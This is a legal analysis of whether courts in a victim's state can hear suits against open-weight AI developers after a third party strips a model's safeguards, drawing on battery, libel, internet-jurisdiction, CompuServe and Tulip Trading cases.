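| Georgia Court of Appeals | Nevada Supreme Court |
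| Minnesota Court of Appeals | California Court of Appeal |

Samsung argues that a company can be sued in a state over the business it chose to do there. It accepts that selling packs for floor cleaners and golf carts connects it to Minnesota, but denies that those sales connect it to a claim about loose cells in vape shops. In its petition, Samsung cites *Cappello v. Restaurant Depot* (2023), in which the First Circuit rejected a suit by a retail customer who had eaten a salad. The supplier dealt only with other businesses in New Hampshire, and the court easily distinguished that market from retail. Samsung also complains that the Minnesota judges identified nothing it could have done to avoid the suit, short of leaving the state.

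Ethridge's lawyers call this the "different-markets theory" and answer that the Constitution limits the power of states, so courts should consider the state as a whole. They argue that if courts may divide a state into markets, there is no clear place to stop. A company might say that it serves large firms but not small ones, or Austin but not Dallas. The maker of an addictive painkiller could claim to serve only patients with proper prescriptions, and a chainsaw maker only adults. The lawyers think these arguments belong to liability, where a jury can consider whether the maker should have foreseen the misuse and done more to prevent it. They also point out that Samsung has no American headquarters, so a person who cannot sue in their home state may have nowhere in the country to sue.

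*Ford* supports both sides. Under Justice Kagan's statement of the rule, what matters is whether the company serves a market for the product in the state, not which customers it wants. But she was describing a case in which Ford advertised the same models to ordinary drivers there, and she left open what would happen if it had marketed them only elsewhere. The fear that companies could define endless markets is convincing when a company merely describes its target customers in a particular way, but less so when it refuses orders, because a judge can check whether it did.

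Coyle and colleagues deny that there is much of a split. They say the courts that found jurisdiction had evidence that the maker shipped its cells directly into the state or signed supply contracts there, and that nearly all the other courts had no such evidence. That explains Indiana and Nevada quite well, but it doesn't explain Texas, where Samsung sold directly into the state and still won. Nor does it explain the California case, in which LG Chem, Samsung's main rival, had sold cells to three electric-vehicle companies in the state. Rubinstein and colleagues add that direct shipping bears on availment, which Samsung had conceded, not on relatedness.

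Andrews and Morgan, who had supported Audi, also filed a brief for Samsung. They would make the stranger's alteration decisive. They describe the cells as "jailbroken", meaning that third parties had removed them from Samsung's packs, and they would allow suit in a state only if the injury came from the product's intended use. Their example is a safe car that someone else refits to burn a dangerous fuel. If it explodes, they say, the victim may have a case, but not against the car's maker, and certainly not outside the maker's home state. Companies could easily follow such a clear rule, but where victims can sue would depend on the maker's own statement of the product's purpose. The Texas and Mississippi supreme courts have both said that misuse is a question of liability.

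Samsung had won in *Ethridge*, but it joined Ethridge in asking the Supreme Court to hear that case, and wanted *Peters* heard alongside it. On 29 June 2026 the Court declined without comment to hear either case, leaving the conflict unresolved (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

The split between state and federal courts is sharpest in Texas. In *Rotax*, Justice Busby thought a federal court would have exercised jurisdiction over the engine maker, though the state court dismissed the case. In battery cases, the state court is the more permissive one. The Texas Supreme Court let a vaper sue LG Chem in *LG Chem America v. Morgan* (2023), while the Fifth Circuit now dismisses such suits. *Rotax* concerned availment (whether the defendant deliberately sought business in the state) and *Morgan* concerned relatedness (whether the claim is connected to that business), so a plaintiff in Texas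 has to work out which is harder to show before choosing a court. Adding a local vape shop as a defendant can keep a case in state court, because federal courts generally cannot hear a state-law claim if any defendant is from the plaintiff's own state.

The Tennessee neighbour would probably end up in state court for the same reason, since he would naturally also sue the Tennessee man who hurt him. The Sixth Circuit's decisions do not bind that court on this question, but they would carry weight, and *Sullivan v. LG Chem* (2023) favours the neighbour. LG Chem had sent 100 sample cells to a Michigan vacuum-cleaner maker and about 50,000 pounds of battery packs to its own subsidiary in the state. It had also signed two supply agreements with Michigan companies, one under Michigan law. The Sixth Circuit found these contacts sufficient for a vaper to sue LG Chem in Michigan over a loose cell.

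### From a loose cell to a derivative model

These cases matter little to a developer with no business in the state. Samsung could concede availment only because it planned to win on relatedness. If the Oregon company's only link to Tennessee is 9,000 free downloads, it will contest availment first, and the battery decisions do not help the neighbour much on that question. They start to matter if the company also sells something in the state.

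Suppose the company sells three Tennessee insurers hosted access to its model, which they use to sort claims. The man still gets his copy, with the safeguards removed, from the German stranger. The company would argue, much as Samsung did, that it served insurers and had nothing to do with people who want a model without safeguards.

Part of the comparison works well. Samsung knew from 2016 that its cells were ending up in e-cigarettes, and a developer today can hardly be surprised when someone removes a model's refusals. Both products are also components that the maker sells to businesses, while the victim is someone else. Toro put Samsung's packs into its own machines, and the insurers would build the model into their own software.

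The alteration is harder to compare. Bratvold relied on the cell Peters bought being the same as the cells in the Minnesota packs. A compressed copy such as Unsloth's is fairly clearly the same model as the original. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which helps the company argue that the stranger's version is a different product. The neighbour could reply that his complaint is about the original model, which the company released with safeguards that came off too easily. That is usually a liability argument, but the judge would have to consider it at the start, because relatedness depends on which product the claim is about.

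The company is in a weaker position than Samsung on permission. Oldham quoted Jones's point that Samsung never authorised the channel that supplied Ethridge, whereas the German stranger acted within the company's permissive licence. In *Peters*, a single contract clause about resale counted against Samsung, and a permissive licence gives much broader permission to everyone who downloads the model.

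Copying also makes a difference, in both directions. A cell is one object, and nobody established where Peters's had been before it reached the shop, so it could in theory have come out of a Minnesota pack. The man's file plainly came from the stranger's page and not from an insurer, so the neighbour would have to rely wholly on the words "relate to". But copying makes it much harder to keep a product within a chosen market. A buyer whose order Samsung refuses has to find cells somewhere else, while someone refused by a developer can get a perfect copy from any other downloader.

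### A licence as the boundary of a market

Suppose the Oregon company's licence bans violence, harassment and any removal of the safeguards. Ethridge's lawyers quote the law professor Ingrid Brunk, who warns that foreign makers can now avoid some American lawsuits by adopting a formal policy against dangerous uses. If she is right, a developer could define its market by listing banned uses, which costs almost nothing.

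Oldham's opinion probably does not go that far. A licence can serve as a warning, but Samsung did more than warn. It asked who was buying and why, and it refused to sell to some of them. A use restriction on an open download page keeps nobody out, because someone who plans to break it can still download the file. The Oregon company therefore could not say, as Samsung could, that it had limited its Texas contacts to approved manufacturers. It could say only that it had asked users to follow its rules. It might still cite Oldham's refusal to set a minimum and argue that a ban on removing safeguards is all that an open release allows, but a judge could fairly answer that the company chose an open release.

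The content of the ban is also a problem. Samsung's market was narrow and easy to describe, but a general-purpose model with a list of forbidden uses is offered to everyone for almost any purpose, so its market is hard to call limited. The restriction would matter more under Andrews and Morgan's rule, because a court would use it to decide what use the developer intended. But Chae and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the most-downloaded models come with a use policy, so most developers would have little evidence of this kind to offer.

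A developer that makes each person apply for the weights, and rejects some applicants, has a much better claim to Samsung's defence. Meta's first Llama model, released only to approved researchers and then leaked, is the closest example. Under Oldham's reasoning, a victim of a leaked copy could not easily rely on Meta's dealings with researchers in Texas. In Minnesota, the answer might depend on whether the developer had already seen one of its models leak. If it then released its next model the same way, it would know that another leak was likely, and that kind of knowledge counted against Samsung in *Peters*.

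## Publications read everywhere: newspapers, blogs and websites

Weights also resemble a publication, because the developer issues one version for everyone and cannot recall it. Much of the American law on where publishers can be sued predates widespread use of the internet and comes mainly from two libel cases that the US Supreme Court decided on 20 March 1984.

### Hustler in New Hampshire, the Enquirer in California

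Kathy Keeton, a New Yorker, sued Hustler magazine for libel in New Hampshire. Her only tie to the state was that a magazine she helped to produce circulated there. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, she chose New Hampshire because the time limit for libel suits had run out everywhere else. Hustler, an Ohio company, sold 10,000 to 15,000 copies a month in the state, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1984) that these sales were enough to give New Hampshire's courts jurisdiction. A publisher that regularly sells a substantial number of copies in a state can expect libel suits there over what it printed. The Court also let Keeton seek damages in New Hampshire for the harm the magazine had done her nationwide.

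In the other case, *Calder v. Jones*, the actress Shirley Jones sued in California, where she lived and worked, over a National Enquirer report that she drank too heavily to do her job. The paper sold about 600,000 of its 5 million copies there, nearly twice as many as in any other state, and did not contest jurisdiction. The reporter and the editor, who both lived in Florida, did contest it. They argued that they were not responsible for the paper's circulation in California, and compared themselves to a welder in Florida who works on a boiler that later explodes in California.

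The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the comparison. Justice Rehnquist wrote that Jones had not accused the two men of "mere untargeted negligence". They had used California sources for a story about a Californian's work in California, and they knew she would suffer most of the harm there. The state was "the focal point both of the story and of the harm suffered".

*Keeton* helps the Tennessee neighbour a little. The Oregon company's 9,000 Tennessee downloads were free, and they number fewer than the copies Hustler sold in New Hampshire in a single month, but a judge might still call them regular circulation. The bigger difficulty is that the copies sold in New Hampshire contained the words Keeton sued over, whereas the man who hurt the neighbour got his file from the German stranger's page, not the company's. *Calder* looks more promising at first, because its two defendants had sold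 nothing in California themselves.

### The effects test and its limits

Lower courts turned *Calder* into the effects test, which requires an intentional act, express aiming and known harm. Parties rarely dispute the intentional act, because the defendant need only have meant to write or post something, not to hurt anyone. Most cases are decided on express aiming.

In *Wealthy, Inc. v. Mulvehill* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that the plaintiffs had met all three elements, at least on the evidence available at that early stage. Dale Buczkowski, who sells coaching, and his company sued John Mulvehill in Nevada over remarks about arrests and money laundering. Both sides agreed that Mulvehill had acted intentionally. The plaintiffs argued that he had also aimed at Nevada, because the supposed events took place there, the remarks concerned a business based there, and he meant them to appear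 on a Nevada influencer's YouTube channel. The parties disputed whether Buczkowski lived in Nevada, but the judges did not need to decide, because libel does harm wherever people read or hear it, and he had a Nevada business and had spent several months in the state.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the test in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a case about a cash seizure at Atlanta airport. Professional gamblers carrying almost $97,000 argued that the officer who seized it knew they lived in Nevada when he helped write a misleading affidavit for keeping the money. Justice Thomas answered that they would have missed the money just as much in California or Mississippi, and felt the loss in Nevada only because they chose to be there. A plaintiff, he wrote, "cannot be the only link between the defendant and the forum".

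Thomas explained that Jones's case was different because people lose their reputation only when others read the story, and a large number of Californians had read this one. The harm therefore connected the writers to California itself, not merely to a woman who lived there. On this reading, *Calder* depends heavily on the nature of libel, so it is less useful to someone suing a developer over a physical injury.

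The gamblers had warned that a ruling against them would protect people who commit fraud over the internet. Thomas replied in a footnote that the case involved physical cash and a physical airport, and left "questions about virtual contacts for another day". *Cleaning Up Digital Pollution*, a law student's article in a law review, noted that the Court had still not given guidance by April 2026 (Bjeldanes). Kleven (2018) argues that a strict reading of *Walden* largely immunises people who commit torts online, because the express-aiming element is so hard to meet. This worry is fair for scams and harassment, where the culprit often knows whom he is hurting but doesn't care where they live.

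### When a website is aimed at a state

Lower courts have mostly agreed that posting something online does not aim it at every place where people can open the page. An early and influential example is *Young v. New Haven Advocate*, which the Fourth Circuit decided on 13 December 2002. Connecticut was sending prisoners to Virginia, and two Connecticut newspapers ran articles about the policy. The warden of a Virginia prison sued in Virginia. He pointed out that the newspapers knew he lived there, that Virginians could read the articles online, and that his reputation had suffered there.

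Davis Wright Tremaine's *4th Circuit Reverses Finding of Personal Jurisdiction in Web Publishing Case* (2002) says the judges asked whether the newspapers had shown an intent to "target and focus on Virginia readers". They had not, because the articles dealt with the policy's effects on prisoners and their families in Connecticut. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2002) quotes the court's view that the websites existed to serve local readers and carry local classified advertisements.

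Kash Patel, now director of the FBI, lost a similar argument in July 2026. Three years earlier he had sued Jim Stewartson, a California blogger, in Patel's home state of Nevada, over posts that called him a "Kremlin asset" and accused him of planning the attack on the US Capitol. Judge Gordon found that the posts addressed "the American body politic writ large" (JURIST, *Federal judge dismisses FBI Director Kash Patel's defamation suit against blogger*, 2026). Stewartson had not visited Nevada since 2016, and Patel had not alleged that any Nevadan subscribed to his newsletter or podcast (Balls & Strikes, 2026). Stewartson had tagged Patel, but the judge found that tagging him in posts unconnected with Nevada "does not target a Nevadan audience" (The Daily Beast, *Judge Tosses Keystone Kash's 'Incompetent Chud' Lawsuit*, 2026). Mulvehill, by contrast, was talking about events in Nevada on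 a Nevadan's channel.

Stewartson took a risk by ignoring the suit for two years. Gordon entered a default judgment of $250,000 against him before he hired a lawyer. A defendant who knew about a suit and objects to jurisdiction only after losing may have a harder time than one who objects at once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Procedural Twist in Kash Patel's Libel Suit Against Substacker Jim Stewartson* (2026) reproduces an order in which Gordon noted that the appeals courts disagree about who must prove the contacts in that situation. The Seventh Circuit puts the burden on the defendant and the Eleventh on the plaintiff. An Oregon developer that ignored a Tennessee suit might therefore have to prove that it had no relevant contacts with Tennessee. Gordon eventually canceled the judgment, but he said he would have made Stewartson pay Patel's legal fees if he had had the power.

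A state legislature cannot get around the rule either. Kansas passed a law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages and lets private plaintiffs enforce it. A mother sued four companies in May 2025, alleging that her son had visited their sites more than 170 times in about three months (Little Apple Post, 2025). *Dismissal of age verification lawsuits against porn sites raises questions* (Hills, 2026) reports that Judge Holly Teeter had dismissed two of the four suits by March 2026. According to Free Speech Coalition's *Kansas Age Verification Lawsuits Dismissed*, the judge reasoned that the two companies had no staff in Kansas and directed no advertising there, and that if a visible website were enough, anyone could sue any website anywhere. The coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, admits that the rulings set no precedent. But a state that makes AI developers liable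 by statute will run into the same limit when a developer has no contacts there.

Mentioning the state in an article doesn't help a plaintiff much either. In June 2026 a Texas judge dismissed a former Nigerian official's suit against an online newspaper, partly because articles referring to Texas did not make Texas the focus of the alleged libel, according to Mealey's *Online News Outlet Defamation Suit Tossed For Lack Of Personal Jurisdiction* (2026).

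### What courts do accept as targeting

A publisher can aim at a state through its subject, as Mulvehill did, or by approaching someone there directly. The Fifth Circuit, for instance, used *Calder* to let Texas courts hear a suit against a New Jersey official over his demands to a Texas company. Regular paying customers are even better evidence that a publisher is aiming at a state. *Doe v. Fenix International Limited* (9th Cir. 2026) concerned the company behind OnlyFans, a subscription site with over 10,000 California subscriptions that took about $400 million a year from California consumers. Relying on *Keeton*, the court found express aiming, although the site worked the same way everywhere. The Ninth Circuit had already dropped the requirement that a defendant single out the state from others in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025).

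The harder cases concern sites that earn little from a state but have a lot of information about where their users are. Armslist runs classified advertisements for guns. In 2016 someone shot a police officer named Stokinger with a gun that had changed hands through the site the year before. Stokinger and his wife sued Armslist in New Hampshire. Their best evidence was that from 2018 the site carried about 16,000 listings a year for guns in New Hampshire. Armslist also let buyers filter by location and advised sellers to label each gun with its location.

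The First Circuit ruled in February 2026. Goldman's *Another Confusing Internet Jurisdiction Opinion* quotes the court's view that these facts, together with some advertising revenue, would show purposeful availment. Armslist objected that it offered the same filter for every state. The court replied that a company that deliberately targets one state still targets it when it targets the others too. But the court doubted that listings from 2018 could have anything to do with a gun sold in 2015, so the Stokingers may still lose on relatedness.

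Goldman, a law professor who has long followed internet cases, finds the opinion baffling. He suspects that courts have begun to treat a company's knowledge of where its users are as proof that it targeted them. If he is right, a model developer would have a reason not to pay a hosting service for location logs, since a log showing 9,000 Tennessee downloads would become evidence against it. That would be perverse, because the same logs could help the developer notice misuse. But Goldman's suspicion probably overstates the ruling. Armslist had built a tool that helped New Hampshire buyers find New Hampshire sellers. A download page for weights is the same for users in Nashville and Oslo, and the developer gains nothing from matching them with anyone nearby.

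### The Australian answer

Three days before *Young*, the High Court of Australia decided *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002) the other way. Barron's, Dow Jones's American financial magazine, had run an article about Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, in print and on a subscription website. About 1,700 of the site's 550,000 subscribers had paid with Australian credit cards. Gutnick sued in his home state of Victoria, and only over harm to his reputation there. Dow Jones argued that it had published the article in New Jersey, where its servers were, and that a publisher could not otherwise know which country's law to follow.

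The High Court rejected this argument. In the main opinion, the court reasoned that people can't read a web page until they download it, so harm to a reputation happens where they download it. Victoria's courts could therefore hear the case and would apply Victoria's law. The judges did not ask whether Dow Jones had aimed at Victoria. They thought publishers were overstating the risk, because people seldom sue in places where nobody has heard of them, and a judgment is worth little where nobody can enforce it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted at the time that American courts have to find minimum contacts, while courts elsewhere may not have to.

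A neighbour in Melbourne would be much better off than one in Tennessee, because Australian court rules generally let a plaintiff serve a foreign defendant when a tort has caused damage in Australia. He could rely on his own injury. Gutnick's point about downloading would help him little, because it locates a libel, which is complete when someone reads it. Downloading a model doesn't injure anyone. The injury comes later, and sometimes in another place, when a person uses the model against a victim. The Oregon company could still ask the court to stay the case as a clearly inappropriate forum, but it would probably fail because the victim, the attacker and the witnesses are all in Melbourne.

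### Weights under the effects test

The American case closest to a release of open weights is *Pavlovich v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2002. Matthew Pavlovich, a student in Indiana, led a project to let computers running Linux play DVDs. The project posted on its website the code of DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVD copy protection. The association that licenses the copy protection sued him in California. The lower courts let the suit go ahead because he knew the program would hurt the film and computer industries there.

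The state's Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three. It held that knowing an industry in California would suffer did not amount to aiming at California. Pavlovich's site sold nothing and was not directed at anyone in the state in particular. Yet the association had a stronger case than the Tennessee neighbour has, because it accused Pavlovich of an intentional wrong against victims he could have named, while the Oregon company published a general-purpose model and had never heard of the neighbour.

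Uploading the weights was plainly intentional, but it was not expressly aimed at Tennessee, because the company designed the file for no particular state and announced it to everybody. The neighbour could respond that the Enquirer's reporter and editor did not distribute their article either, and the Court still counted what they knew about their employer's circulation against them. By the same reasoning, the Oregon company could not blame everything on the hosting service. But the reporter and editor knew that California was the paper's largest market, while Tennessee accounts for 1.8 percent of the model's downloads.

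The element of known harm is also weak. With 500,000 downloads, the company may well expect somebody to misuse the model somewhere, but it has no reason to expect that in Tennessee more than elsewhere. Suppose, though, that a month before the attack the neighbour had written to the company that a man in Tennessee was using the model to stalk him. The company would then have known of a specific danger in Tennessee. On the reasoning in *Walden* and in Patel's case, even that letter would not be a contact with Tennessee, because the neighbour would have created the link himself. It would be powerful evidence on liability if he sued in Oregon.

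A more basic objection is that the neighbour would most likely sue for negligence, which the effects test does not cover. Delikanakis and Thomas (2025), in *Nevada Rejects Calder's Jurisdictional Effects Test in Negligence Cases*, describe a Nevada Supreme Court decision about a passenger who shot a pregnant woman on a Greyhound bus travelling between two California cities. Her child's father sued the bus company in Nevada for careless security. Although the shooter had acted on purpose, the claim against Greyhound was for negligence, so the court refused to use *Calder*. It applied purposeful availment instead, which Greyhound's seventeen bus stations in Nevada easily satisfied. The suit still failed, because nothing Greyhound did in Nevada had led to the shooting in California.

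A suit over a modified model has the same structure, with an intentional attacker and a company accused of carelessness. The neighbour would have to rely on purposeful availment and the stream of commerce, with the difficulties those already pose. He could instead accuse the company of an intentional tort, but he would have to show that it meant to cause harm or was practically certain it would, and releasing a general model with ordinary safeguards doesn't come close to showing either.

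### A release that would meet the test

A Tennessee court would probably treat a release like the following as analogous to *Calder*. Suppose the Oregon company gathers recordings of a Nashville singer from local radio stations and trains a small model only to imitate her voice. Without asking her, it uploads the weights under her name and announces them on a forum for Nashville musicians, suggesting that they stop paying her for studio work. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 2024, lets people sue those who distribute software whose main purpose is to reproduce their voice without permission. The singer could therefore sue over the release itself, without waiting for anyone to misuse the model.

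The company would have acted intentionally, drawn on Tennessee sources, addressed a Tennessee audience and known that the singer would lose work there. Releasing the weights for free would not protect it from suit in Tennessee, since California had jurisdiction over the reporter and the editor in *Calder* even though they sold nothing there.

Removing any of those facts would weaken the singer's case. If the company had announced the model only to the world at large, the subject, the sources and the harm would still support her, but a judge who followed *Young* would ask who in Tennessee the company was trying to reach. If she were an international star who happened to live in Nashville but had fans and employers everywhere, the company would compare itself to Stewartson and might well win.

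A developer can also aim at a state without intending any harm. A model trained to draft eviction notices under Tennessee law, and advertised to Tennessee landlords, is clearly aimed at Tennessee. A tenant who lost her home because of a false notice would probably sue for negligence, so the effects test would not apply. She would not need that test, because Justice O'Connor listed designing a product for a state's market as additional conduct in *Asahi*, and the tenant's claim would arise directly from the use the developer had advertised.

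*Calder* requires a court to assess each defendant's contacts separately. If a stranger had downloaded a general voice model and fine-tuned it on the singer's recordings, the stranger would have aimed at Tennessee, but the model's original developer would only have published a tool. The singer could reach that developer through the effects test only by showing that it took some part in the imitation, for example by helping the stranger train the model on her voice or by promoting the result to people in Nashville.

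## Software uploaded to someone else's service: CompuServe v. Patterson and the Bitcoin developers

Richard Patterson, a Houston lawyer who also wrote software, said he had never been to Ohio, but in the early 1990s he sent his programs to a computer there. In 1996 the Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio and Tennessee, held that an Ohio court could hear a lawsuit against him. The case is more like a release of weights than the cases about cars and batteries are, because Patterson uploaded files to a service in another state and strangers downloaded them from it.

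Patterson distributed shareware through CompuServe, an online network based in Columbus, Ohio. People could try his programs for free and were supposed to pay if they kept using them. According to Brown (1996), in *Compuserve, Incorporated v. Richard S. Patterson*, buyers paid CompuServe in Ohio, and CompuServe kept 15 percent and passed the rest to Patterson. To join the network, he had typed "AGREE" at several points in a standard contract, which incorporated a service agreement governed by Ohio law. From 1991 to 1994 he sent CompuServe 32 files and advertised them on its system. By his own account, he sold less than $650 worth of software to 12 people in Ohio.

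One of Patterson's programs helped people navigate the internet. CompuServe began selling a similar program under names that Patterson considered his own. It changed the name when he objected, but he kept complaining and demanded at least $100,000. CompuServe then sued him in Ohio, asking the court to declare that it had not infringed his rights, and said that about $10.8 million in sales was at stake. Patterson, representing himself, persuaded the trial judge to dismiss the case. Internet Library quotes the judge comparing him to a Texan who joins the network from his own terminal and owes a small fee. The judge doubted that Ohio could hear a suit against such a customer, and thought Patterson's shareware contract and sales made too little difference.

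### Why $650 was enough

The Sixth Circuit reversed. Judge Brown accepted that a contract with an Ohio company would not by itself give Ohio's courts power over Patterson, and that releasing software into the stream of commerce would be "at best a dubious ground for jurisdiction". But Patterson had done both, and he had also kept sending files for about three years and apparently meant to continue.

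The trial judge had given weight to Patterson's small sales in Ohio, but Brown thought the $650 was a poor measure of how much he used the state to do business. CompuServe's subscribers were spread across the country, and Patterson reached all of them through its Ohio system. When someone in another state paid him, the money went through Ohio on its way to Texas. In effect, Brown wrote, CompuServe was his distributor, "albeit electronically and not physically".

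Relatedness was easier to show than in an injury case. Under American law, rights in an unregistered trademark come from using the name in trade. CompuServe said Patterson had marketed his software only on its system, so any rights he had arguably arose in Ohio. His demands for money, which had provoked the lawsuit, were also contacts with Ohio. Brown thought it reasonable to make Patterson defend himself there, because he had knowingly made a connection with Ohio and presumably hoped to profit from it.

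Patterson filed no brief in the appeal and did not appear at the argument, and the judges had to view the evidence in CompuServe's favour because the trial judge had held no hearing. The decision was still influential. A year later, a Pennsylvania judge cited it as a model of real online business when he devised the sliding scale for websites in *Zippo*.

Brown ended by noting that the court had not held that Patterson could be sued in every state where someone bought or used his software. Nor had it considered whether a person from a third state could sue him in Ohio over, for example, a "computer virus" in one of his programs. Brown therefore left open whether the Tennessee neighbour could sue the Oregon company in his own state or in the hosting service's state.

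### An upload to Hugging Face

Like Patterson, the Oregon company chose a service in another state, accepted its terms, sent it a finished file and relied on it to reach everyone else. Foreign developers do the same. For example, the Paris company Mistral put the weights of a trillion-parameter model on Hugging Face in October 2026, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that repeatedly publishes models there has the kind of continuing relationship that counted against Patterson.

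The main difference is that Hugging Face doesn't charge for free weights, so no payments pass through New York on their way to the developer. Brown wrote that the quality of contacts matters more than their number, but he also relied on the fees Patterson earned through CompuServe's service. A student who uploads one model and never returns has a good argument that *CompuServe* does not apply, because Brown distinguished Patterson's dealings from a "one-shot affair". A company that pays Hugging Face for a business plan and uploads a new version every month would find that argument harder to make.

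### What the terms and licences provide

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) choose New York law and require any lawsuit relating to the terms to be brought in New York City. These terms still apply. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' legal documents, had recorded no change on its *Hugging Face Terms of Service* page when it last captured them on 21 October 2026. Its *New York Law Governs Agreement* (2026) counts clauses that choose a governing law at 264 of the 343 platforms it follows.

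Under the terms, uploaders also agree to cover Hugging Face's losses and legal fees from claims over what they post. If an injured person sued Hugging Face over the Oregon company's model, Hugging Face could demand that the company pay, and a dispute about that agreement would go to a New York court. *CompuServe* fits this situation well because it too was a dispute between a service and an author who had agreed to its terms.

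Some model licences contain similar clauses, which usually choose courts near the developer. The NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 2 April, chooses Delaware law and gives the courts of Santa Clara County, California, exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about it. Both sides consent to personal jurisdiction there. NVIDIA gives up very little by consenting, because it is headquartered in Santa Clara and incorporated in Delaware, so courts in both places can already hear any claim against it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* chooses California law and California courts, in the same words as its Llama 3.2 licence.

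NVIDIA's agreement also requires anyone who uses or distributes the model to cover NVIDIA's losses from third-party claims arising from that use. If the Oregon company had copied this wording, it could try to make the German stranger, who distributed an altered copy, or the Tennessee man, who used it, reimburse whatever it had to pay the neighbour. It could bring both claims in its own home court. Neither man is likely to have enough money, though, and Chae and colleagues' doubts about enforcing licence terms against downloaders apply here too.

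Many models have no such clause. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences specify neither a governing law nor a court. NVIDIA's agreement may also cover fewer models in future. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* that the company said in May 2026 it would use a different licence for later releases in four of its model families.

Licences can also lead to direct dealings with companies in a state. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) grants no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A Tennessee insurer above that threshold would need separate permission from Mistral to use a model released under this licence. If Mistral sold the insurer a commercial licence, that sale would be a much clearer contact with Tennessee than any number of anonymous downloads.

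### Why the clauses do not bind the neighbour

A contract binds the people who agree to it. Courts sometimes extend a forum clause to people closely connected with the contract, such as a signatory's parent company, but the neighbour has no such connection, since he never visited Hugging Face or accepted a licence. The Oregon company therefore can't use its licence to move his suit from Tennessee to Oregon. For the same reason, it can't rely on the $50 cap that Hugging Face's terms place on each side's liability, even to third parties, for a free service.

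The neighbour can't enforce the clauses either, because the company agreed to New York courts for disputes relating to Hugging Face's terms, and his claim is about an injury. But he can use the clauses as evidence. Brown counted the choice of Ohio law against Patterson because it showed that he knew he was dealing with Ohio. In *Peters*, the Minnesota clauses in Samsung's supply contracts helped a burned man who wasn't a party to them. Such a clause is evidence only of a connection with the state it names, so one choosing New York may help show that the company sought the benefits of New York's laws, but it doesn't connect the company with Tennessee.

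### Suing where the host is

The neighbour could give up on Tennessee and sue in New York, where the hosting service operates and relatedness would be easier to show. If the German stranger got the original model from the company's page, the company's upload to New York would be a step in the events that led to the injury, unlike any of the 9,000 Tennessee downloads.

He could cite *Licci v. Lebanese Canadian Bank*, in which people injured by Hezbollah rockets in Israel, and relatives of those killed, sued a Beirut bank in New York. The plaintiffs had no relationship with the bank. It had no branch in New York, but it had used an account at a bank there to transfer money dozens of times for a group that the plaintiffs linked to Hezbollah. New York's highest court held in 2012 that this repeated use of the account satisfied the state's long-arm statute, and the Second Circuit found in 2013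 that jurisdiction was constitutional.

A developer that distributes weights through a New York service is in a somewhat similar position, because it uses a New York business to carry out the act the victim complains about. But the *Licci* plaintiffs accused the bank of knowingly moving money for terrorists, while the Oregon company published a general-purpose model for anyone to use. A single upload also involves far less use of New York than dozens of transfers.

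The host's location is another difficulty. Patterson's files were on CompuServe's system in Ohio, but a modern hosting service may keep copies in data centres in several states, and a developer may know only that the service's terms specify New York. If New York's courts can hear the case mainly because of that clause, a contract between the developer and the host would determine where someone outside that contract can sue.

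The option of suing in New York adds little for a victim of the Oregon company, since Oregon's courts can hear any claim against it. It matters more for a victim of Mistral, which has no home state in the United States.

### Bitcoin developers in an English court

English courts can take jurisdiction over a foreign developer without proof that it targeted England. In the best-known case involving open-source developers, a Seychelles company called Tulip Trading sued an association and fifteen individuals in 2021 over about $4 billion in bitcoin. Tulip was linked to Craig Wright, a computer scientist living in Surrey who claimed to have invented bitcoin. Tulip said hackers had stolen the private keys, the secret codes needed to move the coins. None of the defendants lived in England.

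Tulip's case depended on how programmers maintain the software. The code is public and anyone can propose a change, but only people with a password can add it to the official version. Tulip argued that the defendants together controlled the code for four bitcoin networks. It wanted a court to make them write a patch that would move its coins to a new address or give it new keys.

A claimant normally needs the English court's permission to serve a claim on someone abroad. Birss (2023), in *Tulip v Van der Laan*, sets out the test, under which the claimant must satisfy the court on three points:

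- The claim raises a serious issue to be tried, meaning that it has a real rather than a fanciful prospect of success.
- There is a good arguable case that the claim falls within a gateway, one of the listed kinds of connection with England in the court rules.
- England is the appropriate place to hear the dispute.

The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Falk, decided the last two points in Tulip's favour in March 2022. Bitcoin counts as property, and Tulip was arguably resident in England, so the coins were arguably located there and the loss arguably happened there. No other country had a closer connection with the dispute. The developers did not challenge these findings on appeal. Neither gateway depended on the developers' own dealings with England, which would have been central in an American court.

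Falk nevertheless ruled for the developers because she thought Tulip's claim had no real prospect of success.

### What volunteers might owe

Tulip said that the developers were fiduciaries, people who must put someone else's interests before their own. Falk did not think owners could realistically be said to entrust their coins to a changing and unidentified group of programmers. Falk also thought it unrealistic to argue that the developers had to stay in the role and keep issuing updates. A patch for Tulip alone might also harm other users, who rely on the rule that only a private key can move a coin. The developers also said that the people who run the networks would refuse to install such a patch.

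The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed Falk's decision on 3 February 2023. Lord Justice Birss began with a duty that Falk had thought conceivable, not to add a feature that benefits the developers and weakens the owners' security. He then argued that the developers might also have to fix bugs that people reported to them, because nobody else could put a fix into the official code. In that sense, owners had arguably placed their property in the developers' care. He thought it was a further step, but still realistic, to argue that developers had a duty to help an owner whose keys had been stolen, once a court had confirmed who owned the coins.

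Birss did not hold that any of these duties exists. He said that the law would have to develop significantly for Tulip to succeed, and that the facts about control were in dispute. But he relied on the principle that courts should be slow to decide controversial points in a developing area of law on assumed facts. That principle helps anyone suing over a new technology, because a claim's novelty becomes a reason to let it go to trial.

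Tulip's claim never reached trial. On 14 March 2024, at the end of a trial in related cases, Mr Justice Mellor announced that Wright was not Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin. Tulip abandoned its claim on 16 April, while facing a deadline to disclose documents. Mellor (2024) records in *COPA v Wright* that this made Tulip liable for the defendants' costs, and that Wright agreed to pay costs on the indemnity basis, the more generous of the two English measures. The Court of Appeal's ruling therefore remains the main English authority on what open-source developers might owe users, but the court decided only that the question is arguable.

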